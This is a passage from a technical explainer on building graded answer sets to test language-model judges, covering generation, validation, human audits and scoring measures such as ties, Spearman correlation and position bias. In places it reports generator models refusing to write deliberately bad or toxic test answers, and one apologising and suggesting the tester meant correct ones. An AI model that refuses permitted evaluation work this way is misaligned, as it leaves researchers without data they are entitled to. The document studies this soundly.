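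Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the generator's choice of words. Eigler and colleagues removed chance so that the same prompt would always give the same answer. This suits a set with one answer per grade, but a tester who wants many answers of the same grade needs more variety. Bexte and Zesch kept the default temperature of 0.8, and Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, chose 1. Their paper describes part of EvalAssist, an IBM tool that writes test answers for each option in a rubric and for borderline cases between them. They recommend using different models as generator and judge, so that no model grades its own answers.

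### Length and language

The four answers should be about equally long, because judges may prefer longer answers regardless of quality. In 2023, Wu and Aji showed how strong this preference could be. They had GPT-4 answer each of their 40 questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor errors, with several major errors, and with correct facts but written as an advanced or an intermediate learner of English would write. For a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

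GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50, which made 12 answers per question. Twelve answers form 66 pairs, and judges compared each pair in both orders, so the 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two kinds of answer have ratings A and B, the expected share of wins for the first, counting a tie as half a win, is

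1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096. By the formula, the faulty answer should win about 65% of the time. Expert human judges, who saw a sample of 200 comparisons, rated the two kinds almost equally, at 1024 and 1029. When both answers were long, GPT-4 clearly preferred the correct one, by 1482 to 1206. A graded set with short good answers and long faulty ones would therefore mix up the judge's sensitivity to errors with its preference for length.

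The quality of the English can have a similar effect. GPT-4 rated long answers with correct facts but poor grammar at 771, below the 861 it gave long answers with several major factual errors. Unless the rubric covers language, all the answers except perhaps the nonsensical one should be equally fluent.

Models don't always keep to the length a prompt asks for. Bexte and Zesch set a limit of 20 words, but the average answer had about 24. Kim and colleagues counted the sentences in each reference answer and put that number in the prompt, and most answers at all five scores were about 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A tester can also count the words and regenerate any answer that is far too long or short. The format needs the same check, since a grader could identify the good answers by their layout if only they contained bulleted lists.

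### What generators get wrong

Developers train language models to give accurate and helpful answers, so a request for a bad one goes against that training. A generator told to say that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases may do so and then add that the shadow matters only during an eclipse. This correction turns an answer meant to be partly correct into a mostly correct one.

A generated answer may also reveal its own error. If it begins "A common misconception is that", the judge can mark it down without any knowledge of the Moon. When Bexte and Zesch asked for contradictory answers, the model sometimes began by explaining why an answer could be contradictory and then described what a student might say. Several published prompts are meant to prevent such remarks. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 not to use the rubric's keywords in the answer, Santillán Cooper and colleagues told the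 generator not to mention the criteria, and the prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* forbids any explanation of why the second answer is worse.

A tester should still search the answers for words such as "incorrect", "misconception" and "actually", which can indicate that an answer comments on its own error or corrects it. If the comment is separate from the answer, the tester can just delete it. If the correction is part of the explanation, it is better to run the prompt again.

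Some models refuse to write deliberately bad answers. When Bexte and Zesch asked for irrelevant answers, the model apologised in one reply and suggested that they had meant to ask for correct ones. Santillán Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse to write an example they classify as harmful. If a tester saves a refusal by mistake, it may pass for an off-topic answer, but it tests something quite different from a fluent off-topic paragraph, such as one about the Moon landings.

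Other failures are technical. EvalAssist asks for answers in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. When six models each made ten attempts at writing borderline examples, Mixtral Large failed four times, GPT-4o failed twice, and three models never failed. Running the prompt again often solves the problem, so Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend automatic retries. Bexte and Zesch got a few answers in the wrong language, and some with so much jargon that it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

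The hardest failure to notice is an answer that is better than the one requested. In an example from the EvalAssist paper, DeepSeek V3 was prompted to write a toxic reply from a customer service agent to someone who wanted to update their billing details. The model wrote polite instructions and remarked that the system "might be a little finicky".

Partly correct answers are especially likely to miss the intended grade. Bexte and Zesch checked a sample that included 150 answers meant to be partly correct. Only 49 were, while 53 were fully correct and 48 were contradictory or irrelevant. The model did much better with irrelevant answers, getting 119 of 150 right. GPT-4 also sometimes left out the requested errors, so Wu and Aji reviewed all their answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

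The line between incomplete and correct is partly a matter of opinion. The answer "We see the Moon's lit half from different angles" doesn't mention that the Moon orbits the Earth, so a generator might offer it as partly correct, but many teachers would give it full marks. Specifying an error leaves less room for doubt, because an answer that gives the Earth's shadow as the cause of the Moon's phases, and doesn't later correct this, can't be fully correct.

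## Checking that each answer has its intended quality

The intended grade records only the quality the tester asked for. If the generator writes a better or worse answer than requested, the intended grade stays the same, and the test can count the generator's failure as the judge's mistake.

Label errors of this kind lower the scores of good judges. Let e be the share of comparisons in which the labels give the wrong order, and a the share that a judge would get right if every label were correct. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its measured accuracy is

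a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

When e is 5%, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9.

A stronger generator doesn't necessarily make fewer label errors. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), language models played fifth-grade pupils in Norway taking a reading test. Real pupils got 69% of the answers right, while the larger models got close to 98%.

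Some apparent label errors are just normal disagreement between markers. *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026) used real essays as a control to separate the two. Wolfe and Barber took 96 essays by ninth-grade students, 24 at each of four scores, and had a language model imitate each essay in three ways. Experts then scored all 384 essays, real and imitated, without seeing the original scores.

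The experts gave the real essays their original score 71% of the time. They gave the imitations their intended score 72%, 59% or 54% of the time, depending on the prompting method. The best method therefore preserved the intended quality about as well as this check could measure. For the worst method, the experts agreed with only 29% of the top-score labels, compared with 92% for real essays.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

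The RAND tool described by Dev and colleagues builds the checking into the generation. It starts from existing answers with known scores and works as follows:

1. The program sets up a "bucket" for each score level and tracks which ones it has filled for each source answer, so that the finished set covers the scale evenly.
2. To fill a bucket, it puts examples of answers with that score in the generator's prompt.
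3. The generator writes a new answer.
4. A validator checks whether the answer earns the target score. If it doesn't, the program raises the temperature and tries again, up to a maximum that the tester sets.
5. The program compares the new answer with the originals by cosine similarity, which represents texts as lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. This encourages variety.
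6. A person can accept, edit or reject the answer and its label.

Raising the temperature makes the next attempt more likely to differ from the failed one. According to the tool's documentation, RAND's *Reliability Tests*, the purpose is to see whether a judge can distinguish adjacent score levels. This is harder than telling a good answer from nonsense.

Dev and colleagues tried this on PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, with scores from 1 to 6. GPT-4o mini wrote the new essays and Gemini 3 Pro validated them. When Gemini raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini took over as validator and so checked its own work. Four judges then scored the essays:

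| Judge | Exact matches with the intended score | Correlation with the intended score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 of 31 | 0.960 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 of 31 | 0.953 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 of 32 | 0.935 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 of 31 | 0.901 | 0.48 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the judge's score and the intended one. The paper reports a sample of ten per test, but its percentages for this test fit a sample of 31 or 32 essays. The counts in the table are derived from those percentages, which also imply that three of the judges never missed by more than one point.

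The paper's main text gives these correlations and errors for PERSUADE as a whole, but its appendix shows that they come only from the graded essays. When the judges scored paraphrased student essays, Claude's correlation was only 0.33 and Gemini's 0.43. On unaltered student essays, the four judges' average errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points, and every judge did better on the generated essays. A likely reason is that a generated essay normally entered the set only if the validator, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with its label, which favours essays that are easy for language models to score.

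A sample of 31 essays is enough to show that a judge broadly follows the scale. Even for Claude, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.95. But the sample is too small to rank the judges reliably. GPT-4o's 24 exact matches are compatible with a true rate of 60% to 89%, and Claude's 18 with 41% to 74%. With only about five essays per score level, the test also can't show whether a judge has trouble with a particular level. The intervals are probably too narrow, since several of the generated essays may derive from the same student essay.

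Human reviewers accepted the generated essays without changes. For AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, GPT-4o edited records of agents at work. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records that GPT-4o was supposed to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 that it was supposed to improve. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o's safety training.

### RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter checks to longer texts. Each test item is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a research paper or a company's financial report. In one conversation, the assistant makes a single mistake in one turn, such as inventing an answer or refusing a question that the document does answer. Before the generator writes anything, the program chooses which conversation will be worse, which turn will contain the mistake, and which of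 seven types of flaw it will be. A judge gets credit only if it identifies all three.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also validated them. As validator it saw the document and the intended labels, which made its task easier than the judges'. It checked each pair in three layers:

- Coherence: do the plans for the two conversations make sense and fit the labels?
- Adherence: do the conversations follow the plans, with the flaw in the right turn and nowhere else?
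- Grounding: does the document support every factual claim outside the flawed turn?

Tang and colleagues then removed more pairs after 21 judges had marked them:

| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | | 1,200 |
| Coherence check | 6 | 1,194 |
| Adherence check | 163 | 1,031 |
| Grounding check | 210 | 821 |
| All judges right or all wrong | 118 | 703 |
| Human audit | 17 | 686 |
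| Hardest 5% | 34 | 652 |

Pairs on which every judge gets the same result can't help rank the judges. Removing them is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs is not its accuracy on the original set.

Tang and colleagues measured difficulty by giving each pair an Elo-style rating that rises when judges get the pair wrong. The hardest pairs best separate strong judges, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled, because a wrong label makes correct answers count as mistakes and so raises the pair's rating. The human audit found that faulty pairs were concentrated among the hardest, so the researchers dropped the hardest 5%. Putting those pairs back barely changed the ranking of the judges (the rank correlation was at least 0.997).

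For the audit, the researchers themselves read 120 of the 703 pairs and found problems in 17, or 14% (95% interval: 9% to 22%). In some of these 17, the only problem was that the type of flaw was unclear, so the wrong conversation is probably labeled "better" in fewer than 14% of pairs.

Removing the 17 faulty pairs leaves any faulty ones among the 583 pairs that nobody read. If those are faulty at the same rate as the audited pairs, about 14%, there would be about 83 of them. Even if removing the 34 hardest pairs eliminated 34 of these, about 49 would remain in the final set, or 7.5%. This estimate assumes that the audited pairs were a random sample, as the main text states. According to the appendix, however, the auditors reviewed pairs already suspected of being faulty. If so, 14% is too high for the whole set.

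The audit was also not blind, and only one person read each pair. The auditors could see the intended labels, the validator's findings and every judge's verdict. Someone who already knows what the flaw should be may find it more easily than someone who doesn't.

### What a model misses as a validator

Language models tend to approve what they check. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models validate feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. These are older models tested on one kind of task, and newer ones may well catch more.

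A validator's ability to catch bad answers matters most when the generator often fails. Let h be the share of generated answers that have the intended quality, t the chance that the validator accepts one of these, and c the chance that it catches one of the others. By the formula that Jain and colleagues use, the share it accepts is

P = ht + (1 − h)(1 − c),

and the share of accepted answers with a wrong label is (1 − h)(1 − c)/P.

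In Bexte and Zesch's sample, only 49 of the 150 answers meant to be partly correct (about 33%) actually were. If a check accepts 96% of correctly labelled answers but rejects only 25% of mislabelled ones, 62% of the accepted answers would still be mislabelled, compared with 67% before the check. If it rejected 90% of mislabelled answers, the figure would fall to 18%. Replacing rejected answers with new ones doesn't lower this share, because the new answers go through the same weak check.

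Using several validators helps a little. In the same study, a majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting feedback when at least four models flagged it caught 31%.

A model can also check the answers it generated, but its agreement is weak evidence that they have the intended quality. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) had a GPT model grade adequate and inadequate answers it had written. Its grades matched the intended ones 92% to 96% of the time. This shows that the model was consistent, but a model with a misconception could include it in a "good" answer and then grade that answer as adequate.

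Choosing a validator from another company doesn't remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

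*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models used as judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, independent errors would make both wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, which is more than half of each judge's errors. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but those models were right only about two thirds of the time.

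If the judge and the validator share an error, validation can remove the answers that would reveal it. Suppose both accept the false claim that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. The validator would rate an answer containing that claim as fully correct and reject it because it was meant to be only partly correct. The judge would then never be tested on that answer.

### Discarding answers removes hard cases

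Testers often drop any item on which their checks disagree. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), JudgeBench, a test of judges, used a program and a language model to verify answers to its knowledge questions and dropped the cases where the two disagreed.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of such filtering on a different kind of test. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and the model under test has to prefer that one. The tested models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that human checkers supported but a validator model did not. Filtering with the validator raised their scores by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random.

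A check can also reject most examples of one kind of flaw. In *RankJudge*, the adherence check rejected 130 of the 174 pairs meant to contain a disorganized answer, but none of those with an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. A disorganized answer has the right facts in an unhelpful order. If the disorder was mild, the validator didn't accept it as a flaw, and if the generator made the answer too disorganized, the facts could become wrong too. Only 30 of these pairs reached the final set, so the set is a weak test of how well judges detect poor organization.

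A validator should therefore reject obvious failures, such as refusals, and send unclear cases to a person. It also helps to report the number of rejections for each grade and to check some of the rejected answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used a filter to remove ambiguous questions. A person checked both kept and removed questions, and considered some of the removed ones clear. The paper treats this as an acceptable loss of coverage, but that is safe only if the removed questions are no harder than the others.

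### A blind check by people

Doddapaneni and colleagues reviewed every altered answer by hand, but for a large graded set a sample may have to do. The work is worth doing properly, since a tester can use the same set on any number of judges. A blind check could go like this:

1. Finish the automatic checks and stop changing the set.
2. Draw answers at random from each grade, and separately draw some that the validator rejected.
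3. Hide the intended grades, the notes on planted errors, the validator's verdicts and any judges' scores. Shuffle the answers, so that nobody can work out a grade by comparing the four answers to one question.
4. Mix in some answers whose quality experts have already settled, to measure the checkers' own mistakes.
5. Have two people grade each answer separately with the judge's rubric and the reference answer. Let them choose "can't tell".
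6. Have a third person settle disagreements, still without seeing the intended grade. Then compare the results with the labels.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used a similar procedure to check an automatic verifier. Two people independently examined 50 of its decisions, including some of every type. After resolving their disagreements, they confirmed 46 decisions (92%, with a 95% interval from 81.2% to 96.8%), found two errors, and could not decide the remaining two from the evidence.

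The sample has to be random. The verifier in that audit found wrong labels in 23.8% of the questions it checked, but models had disagreed on those questions, so the paper doesn't apply the rate to the full tests. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that combines models' labels with human checks of randomly selected items. In simulations, its estimates remained valid even when the models were biased or made many of the same errors, and better models only reduced the number of human labels needed.

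Suppose a graded set has 200 questions and 800 answers, and people check 50 answers of each grade. The results might be:

| Intended grade | Wrong labels | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Partly correct | 7 of 50 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| Off-topic | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Nonsensical | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| All | 9 of 200 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |

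These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when errors are rare. If p is the share of wrong labels in a sample of n answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The four grades have the same number of answers here, so the overall rate is the average of their rates. If they didn't, the tester would have to weight each grade's rate by its number of answers.

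Most of the mislabelled answers are in one grade, so the overall rate of 4.5% understates their effect on comparisons involving that grade. If all seven mislabelled partly correct answers are in fact fully correct, about 14% of the comparisons between good and partly correct answers are really between two fully correct answers. A perfect judge would score both answers equally and fail these comparisons if the test requires the good answer to score higher. A perfect judge could therefore get 86% on this pair of grades, but if a judge got 86% on good against nonsensical answers, most of the failures would be its own mistakes.

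Correcting the seven answers is not enough, because the 150 partly correct answers that nobody checked probably include about 21 more with wrong labels. The tester should improve the prompt, generate the answers for that grade again and check a new random sample. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many answers. If a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb, so showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 answers with no wrong labels.

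## Scoring a judge on graded answers

Suppose a judge scores the four Moon answers one at a time from 1 to 5. It gives the good answer a 5, the partly correct one a 3, the off-topic one a 2 and the nonsensical one a 1, which matches the intended order. Over hundreds of questions, most judges will also produce some ties and reversals, and the tester has to decide how to count them.

### Four measures

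The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better answer the higher score. With C correct pairs, D reversed pairs and T ties in the whole graded set, the share is

C / (C + D + T).

A judge that ranked the answers at random, without ties, would get 50%.

A stricter measure is the share of questions with all four answers in order. Number the intended grades from 4 (good) down to 1 (nonsensical), and write s₄ to s₁ for the matching scores. The measure is

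(number of questions with s₄ > s₃ > s₂ > s₁) / (number of questions).

Four answers have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would succeed on 1 question in 24, or about 4%. A judge that picked each score at random from 1 to 5 would succeed on only 1 in 125, because most sets of four random scores contain a tie.

Rank correlation gives partial credit within a question. The usual choice is Spearman's correlation, which replaces the judge's scores with their ranks and then applies the ordinary formula for correlation. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If r is the rank of an answer's score (4 for the highest) and g its intended grade, both average 2.5, and

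ρ = Σ(r − 2.5)(g − 2.5) / √(Σ(r − 2.5)² × Σ(g − 2.5)²).

The result is 1 for the intended order and −1 for the reverse.

The tester should calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the intended grades for each question, then average the results. Pooling the answers to all questions mixes the judge's ranking of answers with its tendency to score some questions higher than others. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, because both sets of scores were higher for some prompts than for others. On a graded set, pooling instead lowers the correlation, because every question has the same four grades. A judge that gives 5, 4, 3, 2 on one question and 4, 3, 2, 1 on another has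 ordered both sets of answers perfectly, but its pooled Spearman correlation is only 0.92.

None of these measures shows how far apart the scores are. For that, the tester can average the score difference between adjacent grades over all N questions:

d = (1/N) Σ (score of the higher grade − score of the grade below).

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* includes a similar comparison, but between correct and wholly wrong answers. Four small open models rated one of each for 1,500 questions. Without a reference answer, correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a difference of 1.59 points. With a reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a difference of 3.30. Although correct answers averaged higher in both cases, judges without the reference gave about 27% of them a 3 or less.

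Score differences are also hard to compare across scales. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same responses on several numerical scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. After conversion to a common scale, 19.9% of its scores on tasks that call for judgment differed by more than 10 points from its scores on a five-point scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

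### Counting ties

When a judge gives the same score to two answers with different grades, it has failed to distinguish them. The tester can count the tie as a failure, count it as half a success or leave it out. Half a success is the average result of breaking the tie with a coin toss.

Leaving ties out can make a weak judge look good. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs ended in ties. When both the judge and the reference ranked one answer above the other, they agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting unresolved ties as half a success reduced the agreement rate to 55.2%, not much better than chance.

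A related problem is that rank correlation is undefined when a judge gives all four answers the same score, because the formula then divides by zero. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) points out that evaluators in machine translation usually drop such groups from the average, so a scoring program can raise its result by giving equal scores in difficult cases. The paper rejects counting these groups as 0 because the translations might really be equally good. The answers in a graded set are meant to differ in quality, so 0 is a reasonable value there.

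Two answers may tie because of the scoring method, even if the model can tell them apart. Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. It declared a tie in 3.9% of them, compared with 59.8% when it scored the answers separately. Of the pairs that had tied only because of the judge's scores, it now picked a winner in almost all, and got 78.5% right.

The judge's instructions can produce ties too. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly firm instructions to ignore citations and similar signs of authority. Under the strictest prompts, the judges stopped preferring worse answers for their citations, but they also began to declare ties between answers with the same conclusion when one left out a necessary step. Human checkers had seen that difference clearly. The judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at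 least 93% of the time.

### Showing each pair in both orders

In pairwise judging, an answer's position can affect the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the two answers in 1,120 pairs. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer in either order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% of pairs and Llama 3 8B's in 76.2%.

If the tester always puts the better answer first, a judge that always chooses the first answer gets a perfect score. Randomizing the positions would bring that score down to about 50%, but the tester still couldn't tell which verdicts depended on position. Showing the judge every pair in both orders reveals which ones did.

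The direction of the bias can vary, even for one model. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict after a swap, it had chosen whichever text came first in 97% of such pairs from a collection of school reading passages, but in only 3% from a collection of student essays. A tester therefore can't measure the bias on one collection and apply the same correction to all others.

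*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the verdicts from the two orders. For each of 200 groups of papers, four models each wrote a research proposal, which gave 1,200 pairs. A judge compared each pair in both orders, and a proposal won only if the judge chose it both times. This happened in 950 pairs, and the researchers reported the other 250 separately as order-sensitive. On a graded set, the tester can count opposite verdicts as a tie, since one of them must be right.

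Comparing all six pairs of answers in both orders takes 12 judge calls per question, while scoring the answers separately takes four. Pairwise verdicts also may not form a consistent ranking. A judge may rate the good and partly correct answers as equal, and the partly correct and off-topic answers as equal, yet rate the good answer above the off-topic one. A question therefore counts as fully in order only if all six pairs are correct.

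### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a judge gives the good, partly correct, off-topic and nonsensical answers scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, but ties the good answer with the partly correct one and the off-topic answer with the nonsensical one.

The two 5s tie for ranks 3 and 4, so each gets 3.5, and the two 1s each get 1.5. The numerator of the Spearman formula is then 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) + (−1) × (−1.5) = 4. The denominator is √(4 × 5) = 4.47, so the correlation is 0.89, which would normally be taken as a very good result.

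Other patterns of scores show how misleading the summary can be:

| Scores | Correct pairs | Ties | Reversed pairs | Share correct, ties as half | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 83% | 0.89 |
| 4, 5, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% | 0.80 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 0.77 |

Unlike the 5, 5, 1, 1 judge, the judge in the last row marks as wrong the claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. It still has a lower correlation and fewer correct pairs, because it gives every faulty answer the same score. For marking students' answers as correct or incorrect, it is clearly the better judge.

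Many rubrics suggest giving the off-topic and nonsensical answers the same intended grade, but this makes the correlation even less informative. A judge that gives grades of 5, 5, 1, 1 then scores 0.94, and one that gives 5, 4, 2, 1 scores 0.95. The second judge loses credit for separating two answers that the rubric leaves unranked. It is better to leave that pair out and count only the other five pairs.

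Results must therefore be reported for each pair of grades, with ties and reversals shown separately. For 100 questions, a report might look like this:

| Pair | Correct | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, partly correct | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Good, off-topic | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, nonsensical | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly correct, off-topic | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Partly correct, nonsensical | 99 | 1 | 0 |

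This judge ordered 465 of 500 pairs correctly, or 93%. On 30 of 100 questions, it failed to put the good answer above the partly correct one, and these were most of its 35 failures.

### The DHP discernment score

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical test to compare a judge's scores for good and damaged texts. DHP stands for "discernment of hierarchical perturbation". The researchers took 100 good texts from each of six collections, one of them answers to questions, and damaged them in ways that ranged from deleting a few letters to inventing names. They also created off-topic answers by replacing some answers with answers to other questions. Each judge scored the original and damaged texts separately.

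The scores then went through a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its standard form works like this:

1. For each text, subtract the damaged version's score from the original's.
2. Leave out any differences of zero.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
5. Find p, the probability of a total at least this high if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

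The discernment score converts p to a scale on which higher is better:

D = log₀.₀₅(p) = ln(p) / ln(0.05).

A p of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a D of 1, and a p of 0.0025 gives a D of 2. A D below 1 means the judge did not give the damaged texts significantly lower scores. The judge may have missed the damage, or there may have been too few texts to detect a small drop in scores.

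The test's advantage is that it does not depend on how generous a judge is. In one trial, some models gave the originals high scores and the damaged texts moderate ones, while others gave the originals moderate scores and the damaged texts much lower ones. All of them detected the damage, though their scores would agree with a human marker's to different degrees.

A significant drop can still be small. Suppose a judge lowers its score by one point for 10 of the 100 damaged answers and gives the other 90 the same score as the originals. The test leaves out the 90 ties. The probability that the other ten differences would all be positive by chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, so D is 2.3. The judge passes easily, even though it missed the damage in 90% of the answers and its scores dropped by only 0.1 points on average.

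D also increases with the number of questions. If the same judge lowered 20 scores out of 200, D would double to 4.6 even though the judge marked no better. If it lowered all 100 scores by the same amount, D would be about 23 whether that amount was one point or four. A tester who reports D should therefore also report the number of questions, the share of correct pairs and the average score difference.

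For tasks with several criteria, such as fluency and coherence, the benchmark combines the p-values. The paper's unweighted formula is p = 1/Σ(1/pⱼ), but a harmonic mean would have the number of criteria in the numerator instead of 1. As printed, the formula combines four p-values of 0.2 into 0.05, which gives a D of 1 even though none of the four is significant. This problem doesn't affect the paper's other version, which weights the criteria by experts' votes, or question answering, which has only one criterion.

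The judges are older models. Most had an average D above 1, but on summaries of scientific articles, every model except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 for at least one kind of damage. Because an average can hide such results, the researchers also report each judge's lowest D. A graded set needs a result for each pair of grades for much the same reason.

### How certain the results are

Each pair of grades occurs once per question, so the usual formulas for independent observations apply to a single row of the report above. For example, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 60% to 78% for 70 correct out of 100.

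If a judge has no failures in 100 questions, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. The rule works because the probability of seeing no failures when the true rate is f is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when f is 2.95%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect.

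The overall figure of 465 out of 500 needs more care because the five comparisons on each question aren't independent. Three of them use the good answer's score, so if the judge wrongly gives that answer a 1, all three will probably fail. In the extreme case where all five always succeeded or failed together, the 500 comparisons would contain only as much information as 100, and the correct interval would be √5 (about 2.2) times as wide as the one the simple formula gives.

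*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for such groups, called a clustered standard error, which increases with the correlation inside each group. A tester can also resample by question, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the scores for each question drawn, and count them again whenever the question repeats.
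3. Recalculate the measure.
4. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two judges, the tester uses the same draw for both each time and records the difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* reports intervals 11% to 27% wider when resampling its 200 groups of papers than when resampling its 1,200 pairs, though the ranking of the four models didn't change. If several questions in a graded set come from the same passage, the tester should resample passages.

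*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal curve for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, including tests with grouped questions. The bootstrap also fails when a judge made no mistakes in the original sample, because no resample can contain a mistake and the interval has zero width. The 3/n rule is the better choice in that case, with n as the number of questions. If a judge has no failures in 500 comparisons on 100 questions, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/100, or 3%, rather than 3/500, or 0.6%.

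### When the judge sees the answers together

A tester could save calls by putting all four answers in one prompt and asking for four scores, but the score for one answer might then depend on the others.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges rated the same answer twice, once by itself and once with statements from six named people who had supposedly discussed the question. The six were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when the six were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and two smaller models did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. Since the answers were identical, the changes in ratings must have come from the judges.

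The judges in that study rated one answer at a time. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the effect of grading many items in one prompt. They randomly divided 2,000 items into batches of 25, then divided them again into different batches. When five small open models graded short student answers or looked for harm in social media comments, 11% to 22% of their decisions changed. For four larger ones, 6% to 15% changed. One model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone, but only partly correct in two of three batches.

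Overall agreement with human labels stayed almost the same, so an average score wouldn't have revealed these changes. Decisions about star ratings for reviews, an easier task, changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the time. On a graded set, decisions would therefore probably change more often for the partly correct answer than for the nonsensical one.

A judge that sees all four answers to a question together could also use one to mark another. For example, a judge that would otherwise accept the Earth's shadow as the cause of the Moon's phases might mark that answer down because the good answer gives a different cause. It couldn't make that comparison when marking a single student's answer. The direction of the effect varies between judges, so the tester can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If the judge will mark answers one at a time in use, the test should give it each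 answer in a separate call.

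## Why the quality gaps are made large and what judges miss when they are small

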